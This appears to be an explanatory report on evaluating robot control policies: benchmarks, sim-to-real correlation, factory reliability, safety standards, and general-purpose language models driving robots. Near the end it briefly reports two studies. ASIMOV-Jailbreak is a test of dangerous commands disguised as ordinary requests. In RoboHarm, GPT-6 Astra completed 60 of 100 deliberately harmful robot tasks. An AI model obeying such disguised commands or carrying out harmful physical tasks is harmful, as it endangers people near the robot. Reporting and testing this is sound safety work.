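Throughput, the number of tasks completed per hour, accounts for both success rate and speed. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 30 seconds per attempt completes 108 tasks an hour, while one that succeeds 95% of the time and takes 60 seconds completes 57. The faster policy also fails 12 times an hour, compared with 3 for the slower one, so the better choice depends on how serious a failure is. According to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, 29.6% of papers report how fast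 the model runs, and only 4.0% report any safety measure, such as collisions.

### Comparing policies across laboratories

Controlled tests in one laboratory cover few rooms and objects. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) dropped fixed tasks and spread testing across seven universities that own the same type of robot arm. An evaluator sets up a scene and writes an instruction of their choice, then receives two anonymous policies from a central server. Both policies attempt the task from closely matched starts. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why.

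To turn these preferences into ratings, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and sets the chance that A beats B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, the difference in strength is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If B also beats C in 75%, the model predicts that A will beat C in 90%, even if nobody has compared them. Software calculates the strengths that make all the recorded preferences most likely. Elo ratings, used in chess, apply the same idea but update after every match.

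The simple model treats every comparison alike, although some tasks reveal more than others. If A and B succeed at a hard task 5% and 2% of the time, A succeeds where B fails in about 5% of comparisons. With success rates of 60% and 40%, this happens in 36%. Atreya and colleagues therefore extend the model with groups of tasks:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\bigr].$$

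Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is that group's difficulty, and $\psi_{A,t}$ accounts for policy A being unusually good or bad in that group. The software infers the groups from the preferences alone.

RoboArena compared seven policies in 612 pairwise tests. After each test, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts, which provided a reference ranking. The pairwise ratings matched this reference better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did, and they were close to it after about 100 comparisons. The design of this comparison partly favours RoboArena, since the reference ranking comes from the same scenes and tasks as the pairwise tests.

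A roughly correct ranking also doesn't prove that each policy is better than the one ranked below it. Snyder and colleagues needed 1,419 rollouts to separate four of the policies from one another using N-SCORE.

Preferences contain information that progress scores don't. Evaluators often gave two policies the same score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. But ratings are only relative, so the best policy in the pool may still fail at most tasks.

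### The saturation of LIBERO

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but a benchmark stops being useful for ranking the best models when they all score near the maximum, as has happened with LIBERO. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* finds several recent models scoring above 98%. A standard LIBERO test has 2,000 attempts, 50 for each of 40 tasks. Reliably telling 98% from 99% takes about 2,300 attempts per model, and telling 98% from 98.5% takes nearly 11,000.

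LIBERO scores are also a poor guide to performance on real robots, a larger problem that more trials would not fix. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several published policies on LIBERO and ran 4,500 attempts with each. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on a real arm ranged from poor to good.

Newer versions make the tasks harder by changing the conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) has 10,030 altered tasks. Without further training, one model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on the original tasks and 80.03% on the altered ones. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), two models that both scored 95.00% on the unaltered tasks differed by 7.71 percentage points when conditions changed. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changes only the robot's hardware and set-up, such as camera mounting, control rate and table height. Average success over nine models fell from 93.2% to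 76.7% with medium changes and to 50.9% with the largest. These tests reveal differences between models again, but a harder simulation does not necessarily predict real performance better.

### Does a simulator rank policies correctly?

To find out, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on real robots. Let $R_i$ be the real score of policy $i$, $S_i$ its simulated score, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ the averages. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

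$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(S_i-\bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}}.$$

The correlation $r$ between simulated and real scores is 1 when they fall exactly on an upward-sloping line. But $r$ stays the same if the simulator adds 20 points to every score, and it can be high even when the simulator ranks the wrong policy first. Suppose three policies score 80%, 60% and 30% on a real robot and 70%, 75% and 20% in simulation. The correlation is 0.88, but the simulator ranks the best policy second.

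Researchers therefore add a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real scores between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences across all policies. In the example, the top two policies each have a violation of 20 points and the third has none, so the result is 13.3 points. A perfect ranking gives zero. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also recommends Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, because Pearson correlation is unstable when the real scores are close together.

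SIMPLER, from 2024, simulated two specific robot set-ups and pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects. Its scores correlated strongly with real performance on those set-ups. However, most current policies use a moving wrist camera, and a fixed photograph can't show what that camera would see.

PolaRiS replaces the photograph with a three-dimensional reconstruction, like those that developers build for training. It builds the scene from a two- to five-minute video and uses a separate model to generate the objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work. Before testing, each policy trains briefly on simulated demonstrations from other scenes, because small differences in lighting and shadows otherwise distort the ranking.

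Across six scenes, the correlation between PolaRiS results and real results averaged 0.9, and the lowest was 0.81. Each scene had four policies, with 20 real attempts per policy. With only four points per scene, $r$ must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so the consistency across scenes is better evidence than the correlation in any one scene. Jain and colleagues do not regard PolaRiS as a full replacement for real tests, since it leaves out soft objects and complicated contact.

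Two simulators showed similar agreement with real results. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks and four policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found 0.96 with 752 real pick-up tasks from RoboArena. The agreement was less certain for opening and closing things, because fewer real results were available.

### Testing inside a video model

Some researchers replace the physics simulator with a learned world model that generates video, as described earlier. The policy acts on the generated images, and a person or an automatic judge decides from the video whether the robot succeeded. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes evaluating such a world model mainly by how well its scores agree with real outcomes.

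*RoboWorld* (2026) repeated RoboArena's tests for eight policies in 100 hours of computing on one data-centre graphics processor. Its scores correlated with RoboArena's real-robot leaderboard at 0.989. Other studies compare their scores with those from another simulator, so they are weaker evidence about real robots. For example, *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as the LIBERO simulator, and the scores differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

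Video models can also show a robot succeeding when the real robot would fail. If the gripper closes beside a cup, the video may show the cup rising anyway. In *DreamTrue* (2026), this raised the scores of weak policies most. A line fitted to the uncorrected results predicts a score of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds. Training the video model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that video models made tasks too easy, although it had only five real attempts for each policy on each task for comparison.

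Video models can also score policies too low. A second model in the *PrimeSim* study underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, which would make it a poor tool for choosing between good candidates. In Jain and colleagues' tests, an open video model often generated false outcomes when the gripper touched an object, so it ranked policies wrongly.

A high correlation between simulated and real performance may also not hold for the next policy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but the 20 start positions for each task came from the range the video model was trained on. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a new policy may reach unfamiliar states or exploit an error in the model. If the policy has also practised inside that model, its simulated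 score could rise while its real performance falls.

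## Reliability in working shifts

In most laboratory tests, someone puts the objects back after every attempt. A robot on a working shift gets no such reset. The next part arrives whether or not the robot has dealt with the last one, and somebody has to sort out each failure.

A robot that picks up one part every 30 seconds attempts 960 picks in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 96% of the time, about 38 picks fail, or one every 12.5 minutes on average. To average one failure per shift, it needs a success rate of about 99.9%, and even then more than 60% of shifts would have at least one failure.

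### From failures to interventions

A factory that employs such a robot needs several measures besides the success rate:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cycle time | Time from the start of one item to the start of the next |
| Items per hour | Items finished correctly, with all stops included |
| Time between interventions | Average working time before a person must help, correct or reset the robot |
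| Recovery time | Time from a failure until normal work resumes |
| Damage | Parts or equipment broken per shift |
| Robots per supervisor | Number of robots that one person can keep running |

Let $t$ be the cycle time, $p$ the success rate, $c$ the share of failures that the robot repairs by itself, and $R$ the time a person needs to deal with each of the others. The average working time between interventions is

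$$T = \frac{t}{(1-p)(1-c)}.$$

If the person also finishes the failed item, and the robot's own repairs take little time, the robot completes $3600/\bigl(t + (1-p)(1-c)R\bigr)$ items per hour, with times in seconds. One person can look after at most $(T+R)/R$ robots. For a 30-second cycle, two minutes per intervention and no self-repair, this gives:

| Success rate | Failures in 960 picks | Time between interventions | Items per hour | Robots per supervisor, at most |
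|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96 | 5 minutes | 86 | 3 |
| 96% | 38 | 12.5 minutes | 103 | 7 |
| 99% | 10 | 50 minutes | 115 | 26 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 8.3 hours | 120 | 251 |

The supervisor of seven robots at 96% would be constantly busy, and robots would often wait for help. The last two rows show nearly the same number of items per hour, the measure on which π\*0.6 improved so much, although one robot needs help ten times as often as the other.

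A robot that succeeds 96% of the time and fails 38 times a shift needs help about four times if it can fix nine in ten of those failures itself. To need help only once, it would have to fix 37 of the 38.

A robot can correct a mistake and still finish too late. If it has 37 seconds to load a machine and normally takes 30, a second grasp that adds 15 seconds holds up the line. Damage needs to be counted separately, because a bent bracket and one left in its bin lower the success rate by the same amount.

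### Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz

The 96% in this example is a real result. On 10 November 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA as its most capable so far. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists individual results, in percent:

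| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5 | 100 |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0 | 93 |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on the table | 29 | 75 |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0 | 70 |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0 | 62 |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0 | 52 |
| Fold trousers | 0 | 40 |

智东西 describes the overall gains as relative, so 100% means a doubling. Every task in the table improved by more than that, which suggests that the range refers to averages over groups of tasks. The earlier model could not do five of the seven tasks at all. These gains are large, but the robot still fails to fold trousers in 60% of attempts, which is far too often for paid work.

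The factory trial involved a narrower task. On working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order in which the cars needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the work. Together they reached the 96%. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had markedly improved performance, and that it fell only slightly on the real line. But Apptronik's robots had already been on trial at Mercedes-Benz plants for about a year when the carmaker decided to buy a stake in the company, as heise online's *Humanoid robots* reported.

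凤凰网科技 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task lasted, how many trials it ran or how fast the line moved. Neither Chinese report gives the number of interventions. Without the trial count, readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the 96% figure.

The meaning of the 96% also depends on what counted as one attempt. If a container holds ten brackets and the 96% refers to single brackets, only about 66% of containers are entirely correct. If it refers to whole containers, the robot gets about 99.6% of brackets right. At 960 brackets per shift, the first reading means 38 misplaced or missing brackets and the second about four.

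A commenter quoted by 智东西 wrote that on an assembly line the remaining 4% is what matters. Unnoticed failures are especially risky because a wrong bracket in the container may reach the car. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the July 2026 version of the supervising model found the right moment in a video with 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. If it detected failed picks equally well, it would still miss about three of the 38. This estimate is rough at best, because finding a moment in a video and judging a grasp are different tasks.

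### Other robots at work

Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* assesses robots in 2026 by reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and how well their skills transfer to new settings. It notes that data on some of these are limited. The published figures are also hard to compare because each developer counts something different.

Figure's humanoid robots loaded sheet-metal parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, placing three parts on a welding fixture in each cycle. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots worked more than 1,250 hours in 10-hour shifts, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. The company's goals were to complete each cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 for loading, to place all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles, and to have no interventions during a shift.

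These goals are demanding. A 10-hour shift fits about 428 such cycles, so a 99% success rate allows four wrong loads, and the robot would have to correct all four without help. If errors on the three parts are independent, each part needs a success rate of about 99.7%.

At three parts per cycle, loading 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. Over 1,250 hours, that averages about 150 seconds per cycle, well above the required 84. The robot may still have been fast enough, because the hours may include waiting, line stops and the first weeks of the trial. Cycle time and items per hour can therefore give very different impressions of the same deployment.

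In a June 2026 statement, BMW press officer Torka called the deployment successful and announced that the next robot, Figure 03, would start sequencing parts, a job much like Apollo 2's. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* presents this as more complex than loading sheet metal. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* describes it more cautiously, as a test of where humanoids can add value. BMW's decision to continue is some evidence that the first trial went well, but it doesn't show how often people had to intervene.

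RL-100, a method that starts from human demonstrations and improves the policy through practice on real robots, has the best success rate of the three. It succeeded in all 1,000 attempts across eight tasks, under a protocol fixed beforehand, and a robot using it ran a juice stand in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failure. The 1,000 successes do not establish a rate as low as one failure per shift, which would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, as calculated earlier. The juice stand run does not establish it either, because a machine that fails every 2.3 hours on average would still get through seven hours without a failure about one time in 20.

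### A kitchen and an assembly line

Google DeepMind's announcement presents laundry and car parts as examples of one model's range. O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, objects that the two jobs have opposite requirements. A robot that misses the corner of a shirt tries again and loses a second, but one that drops a bracket on a production line stops the station, and work backs up behind it. A plant manager therefore cares less about the number of skills than about running thousands of cycles at one station without a manual reset. For an even chance of completing 5,000 cycles in a row without a failure, the robot needs a success rate of 99.986% per cycle.

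But the factory is easier in other ways. The bins, brackets and lighting stay almost the same, so a failure that happens once will probably happen again, and developers can train on it. CLIFT, a method that turns failures during use into new training examples, made a Google robot model nearly perfect at several precise contact tasks after two rounds of training. The factory also has a technician close by. In a home there is no technician, and the robot's next failure may involve a different object in a different room.

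A household robot can therefore be slow and clumsy as long as it detects and corrects its own mistakes and breaks nothing. It has to handle far more variety than a factory robot, which has to succeed over far more repetitions, and a robot can be reliable in one of these ways without being reliable in the other. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said in July 2026 that true dexterity was still a distant goal and that robots need many more attempts than people do to learn from a mistake, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

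### Limits on force and speed

A robot failure can waste time or damage a workpiece, and near people it can also cause an injury. The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including the gripper, workpieces and surroundings. The standard requires a risk assessment, emergency and protective stops, and protection against cyberattacks that could affect safety. When a person guides the robot manually at reduced speed, it may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second.

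The 2025 edition also includes the rules for people and robots sharing a space, which used to be in a separate guideline, ISO/TS 15066. It uses "collaborative" to describe applications rather than robots, because even a slow, soft arm is dangerous when it holds a knife.

One option is to limit force. The older guideline allows up to 140 newtons on a hand trapped between the robot and a surface. An arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, like the stiff one in the plug example, reaches that limit when the hand stops it 28 millimetres short of its target.

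The other option is to keep a distance and stop in time. In simplified form, the distance must be at least

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + d_s + C,$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's, $T_r$ the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ the time the robot takes to stop, $d_s$ the distance it covers while stopping, and $C$ an allowance for measurement errors and outstretched arms. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stop that takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres, $S$ is 0.89 metres plus $C$. If the system needs 0.6 seconds to notice the person, as a large model easily might, the distance grows to 2.19 metres plus $C$.

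A *protective stop* halts the robot when a sensor detects that a limit has been reached. These stops reduce working time even when no pick fails. If someone walks past every ten minutes and the robot waits 20 seconds each time, it loses 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

The Next Web reports that Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 also halts the robot when someone comes close and lets it resume once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that its stopping feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory would still need a certified scanner or a fence.

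### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power and locking the brakes is usually safe for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid stopped this way falls over. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall, with its mass spread evenly, topples from upright, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second, 28 times the speed limit for manual guidance.

The robot must therefore keep its motors running to stop safely, perhaps by taking a step or kneeling down. This makes the balance controller part of the safety system. In Figure's Helix 02, for example, a neural network controls balance. SiliconANGLE reports that Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can adjust a robot's centre of gravity to make falls less likely, but that does not prove that falls are rare enough.

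ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, but it was still a draft in 2025. Until such a standard applies, the simplest protection is to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

Many robot safety functions must reach performance level d, which means averaging less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can justify that figure for a conventional stop circuit because they know how often its parts fail, duplicate the critical ones and can inspect the small program that connects them.

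None of this works for a policy with billions of parameters. Its dangerous failures come mostly from unfamiliar inputs rather than worn parts, and a second copy of the same model would make the same mistake. Developers would need about 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure to establish the figure with 95% confidence by testing alone. That is about 2,400 times as long as Figure's robots worked at BMW. The evidence would apply only to conditions like those in the test, and it might no longer hold after the model was retrained.

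Developers can avoid much of this problem by certifying a conventional controller that sits between the policy and the motors. This controller limits speed, force and workspace, whatever the policy outputs. It can prevent a hard blow, but it cannot detect whether a cup is empty or full of hot coffee, or whether an instruction is dangerous.

For such hazards, developers rely on further learned safeguards. Gemini Robotics 2.5 adjusts its movements while working to avoid hitting obstacles and people. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safe completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people, but doesn't give the starting rates. If the 43% is a relative increase from, say, 60%, the robot would still fail to finish safely in about one attempt in seven.

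Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test with hundreds of dangerous commands disguised as ordinary requests. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. As 凤凰网科技 points out, the 99.5% score is not for Gemini Robotics 2.5. If each disguised command had an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

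## General-purpose language models as robot controllers

A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra understands written instructions far better than any of the VLAs described so far. Connecting it to a robot therefore shows which failures remain when language and reasoning are no longer the main limitation.

Before July 2026, language models that controlled robots mostly planned the steps and left the movement to other software. That month, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) examined several models with more direct control, including motor commands in some tests. In Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog, Claude models still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The following week, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the picture was good by the fifth attempt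 (Williams, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026).

### One decision at a time

Much of the testing since then has used *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and real tasks for two-armed robots. In the simulated tests in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, each round of control works as follows:

1. The harness, the software between model and robot, sends GPT-6 Astra images from the head and both wrists, along with the joint angles and gripper positions.
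2. The model compares these with the instruction and its earlier actions. It can run small programs to help with the geometry.
3. For each arm, it returns a gripper position, an orientation and a command to open or close. The position may be at most 5 centimetres from the current one.
4. Conventional software converts these targets into joint angles and moves the arms for up to 0.4 seconds.
5. The harness sends new images, and the model checks what the movement did.

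The harness does not give the model the objects' exact positions or any contact information, so the model has to infer both from the images. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement per attempt. GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computing per attempt, during which the simulation was paused.

### Twelve benchmarks, with extra steps

The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra two kinds of help. Before each test, the model studied any available demonstrations from the benchmark and wrote a package of notes, example movements, reference images and programs for itself. It had ten demonstrations for most RoboDojo tasks. This was *in-context learning*, because the model's parameters did not change. The researchers also let most unfinished attempts continue for up to ten times the usual number of steps, without resetting the scene.

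The table gives success rates in percent. The third and fourth columns come from the same attempts, measured at two points.

| Benchmark | Best other published result listed | GPT-6 Astra, standard steps | GPT-6 Astra, up to ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ | 82.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| LIBERO-PRO | 92.6 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | 44.0 | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| RoboDojo | 31.4 | 27.6 | 81.9 |
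| RoboLab | 42.9 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| SIMPLE (humanoid) | 92.5 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| BEHAVIOR (household chores) | 14.8 | 37.0 | Not run |
| DexJoCo (robot hands) | 40.3 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| Bench2Dex (robot hands) | 25.5 | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| VLN-CE RxR (navigation) | 76.5 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| VLN-CE R2R (navigation) | 81.3 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| LHPR-VLN (long navigation) | 5.3 | 25.4 | 28.9 |

On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, VLAs repeated memorised movements when the task changed. GPT-6 Astra almost never did this, although its notes drew on earlier exploration of the same kinds of task. Another system built on GPT-6 Astra had already reached 92.6%. The first problem discussed in this report, following the instruction, is thus close to solved for these tasks.

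The lead on RoboDojo depends on the extra steps. At the standard limit, GPT-6 Astra alone was slightly behind the best other system. Extra steps helped most with precise tasks, where success rose from 15% to 87.5%, because the model could look again after a miss and correct itself. Even with extra steps, success was only 67.5% on tasks with new kinds of goals and no demonstrations of their own, the lowest of any group. The other systems had only the standard number of steps, so the last column does not show how they would have done with more.

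The study compares the 37.0% on BEHAVIOR with 14.8%, but the winners of the 2026 BEHAVIOR challenge used a specialised policy to complete 48.2% of attempts on hidden scenes. The test scenes differed, but these results don't suggest that GPT-6 Astra is ahead on long chores.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all five attempts at RoboDojo's task of filling a pen holder when it used the extra steps. Each attempt took an average of 4.4 hours of computing and 55 million tokens, or about $55 at the study's rough price of a dollar per million tokens. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) points out that a person needs a few seconds to put a pen in a holder.

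### Mistakes that more steps did not fix

Extra steps help only if the model can identify what is still wrong. GPT-6 Astra concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the image, without checking whether the peg went through the handle. On later tries, it assumed that it had grasped the mug because the fingers had closed, and the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, it reported that the four pieces formed the required rectangle, but when the test did not end, it kept adjusting them until it had pulled them apart again.

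It also undid finished work. After storing a laptop and hanging headphones on their stand, it went back to straighten one earcup, pulled the headphones off, and ran out of steps before getting them back on. These are errors of perception and contact more than of planning, since in each case the model was working toward the correct end state.

### Joint angles, gripper targets and help from a VLA

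*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tests how much the harness matters by changing one part of it at a time on RoboDojo. It also combines GPT-6 Astra with a version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo demonstrations.

| Set-up | Success rate | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, one gripper target at a time | 15.6% | 2.6 million |
| Joint angles instead of gripper targets | 9.7% | 1.1 million |
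| Directions and distances, such as "left 2 cm" | 18.1% | 1.9 million |
| Always four gripper targets at a time | 11.4% | 0.4 million |
| One to four targets, as the model chooses | 20.0% | 1.1 million |
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None |
| GPT-6 Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 moves | 5.8% | 0.4 million |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews each movement π0.5 proposes | 23.6% | 7.7 million |
| GPT-6 Astra reviews four movements at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million |
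| GPT-6 Astra alone, with demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million |
| Demonstrations and review of π0.5 together | 54.2% | 19.3 million |

Setting subgoals for π0.5 did not help, which suggests that the trouble was not its choice of next step. The result improved only when GPT-6 Astra could correct π0.5's movements before the robot made them. To allow this, the harness converted π0.5's joint movements into gripper movements, which GPT-6 Astra could accept, change or reject. Together with the poor result for joint angles, this suggests that GPT-6 Astra can work out where the gripper should go but is less good at working out how the arm's joints should bend to get it there. Ordinary software already calculates those joint angles exactly.

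*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the Chinese robotics company Galbot, compared direct control with the same kind of partnership. On ten RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 attempts alone and in 24 of 50 when it reviewed π0.5's proposals. In the partnership, 86% of the control steps came from π0.5, so a few corrections had a large effect. The difference was greater with simulated five-fingered hands. On a 100-point progress scale, GPT-6 Astra scored 16.6 alone, π0.5 scored 44.2 alone, and the two together scored 61.6. The hands often pushed the object away as the fingers closed.

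Combining the two models did not always improve results. On ten RoboLab tasks, mostly picking up named objects with one arm, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 of 50 with π0.5, which succeeded in only 18 alone. π0.5 had not been trained on this benchmark, and its proposals were often a poor starting point. GPT-6 Astra's 98% success rate on these ten tasks also depended heavily on which tasks were chosen, since its rate over all 120 RoboLab tasks was 57.1% at the standard limit.

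Walking was the task least suited to a slow model. In one 30-second run, Galbot's harness called GPT-6 Astra 250 times, at an average of 39.86 seconds per call. The calls took nearly 2.8 hours in total, and the simulation was paused during each one. None of five attempts at the obstacle course reached the goal. GPT-6 Astra did much better at choosing where to go, following 92% of route instructions in a navigation test that left out leg movements.

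### Real arms, hands and a humanoid

In the tests on physical robots in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, GPT-6 Astra controlled eight robots, including single arms, a wheeled robot and a Unitree G1 humanoid, without training for any of them. It was given only written information about each robot, with no demonstrations, and usually had an hour per attempt.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
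| Pick up and place rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Pick up and drop an object with the humanoid | 2 of 3 |
| Fold cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Navigate and search with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Insert a plug | 0 of 11 |

These samples are small, so the true success rate could be as low as 73% for rigid objects and as high as 28% for plugs. The difference is still too large to be chance, and an independent test found the same pattern. Robocurve, a start-up that builds real-robot tests, had GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl and fit a round puzzle piece into its recess. The model succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the block and 2 of 20 with the puzzle piece, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

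In simulation, GPT-6 Astra plugged in a charger in all five of its RoboDojo attempts when given extra steps. On real robots, hardware faults cut some attempts short. Two of the three insertion attempts on one arm ended when a collision triggered a joint fault. Repeated grasping heated a robot hand to 62 °C and interrupted the attempt, and an overheated torso ended both runs of a flower-collecting task. The humanoid spent about 90% of each run waiting for the model, and one manipulation attempt took more than an hour.

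The difficulty with plugs came partly from outside the model. With compliant control and force readings, GPT-6 Astra inserted most connectors in the study by Shan and colleagues. Touch readings also help. 虎嗅网 describes a Tsinghua test called TacTalent, in which the model received the readings as images alongside the camera view. Its average success rate rose from 76.3% to 93.8% on one set of touch tasks, and from 30% to 90% on pulling out a key.

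With robot hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three grasps when it had to work out the finger positions itself. It succeeded three times out of three when a person wrote the grasps in advance and the model only had to choose and place them.

The researchers also built a simulated flat in which time keeps running while the model thinks. They gave GPT-6 Astra everyday requests and no demonstrations. It opened the fridge to put milk away, switched to carrying fruit, and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. It pushed an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed. While frying an egg, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner did not go off until about 90 seconds after that, and the egg was charred. The same delay would not have mattered in a chatbot's reply.

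A model that can control a robot well does not necessarily refuse harmful tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* cites RoboHarm, a study in which GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of 100 deliberately harmful tasks with a robot arm and refused only two.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, soon surpassed these results. The robotics company XDOF tested it on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra in the test two months earlier. The protocol calls for 30 attempts per task, or 480 in all, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

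The largest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, from 10% to 90%. The new model was also the first to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt, a task earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts. The robot has no touch sensors and can't adjust its movements while it waits for the model, which makes success with soft objects more surprising. The average wait fell from 15 seconds to 10.1. XDOF expects models to come close to the maximum score soon.

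Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) compares several models on a simulated Unitree G1. It follows an October test with a real robot arm. Each model gets five practice attempts per task, keeps only the notes and programs it wrote, and then makes ten attempts in new rooms. Partial progress earns partial credit.

| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
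|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The averages combine very different results on individual tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The piano and abacus tasks require some reasoning and then a press or a push in a known place, while laundry requires the robot to gather up something soft that changes shape as it moves.

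RoboDojo-RC tests policies on real robots. On its hardest tasks, the best language model finishes one attempt in ten, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens.

### What Playground's trend measures

Playground, which runs a leaderboard for robot policies, combines results from many benchmarks into a Robot Intelligence Index. The ratings work like those in chess. If policies A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark are

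$$10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}.$$

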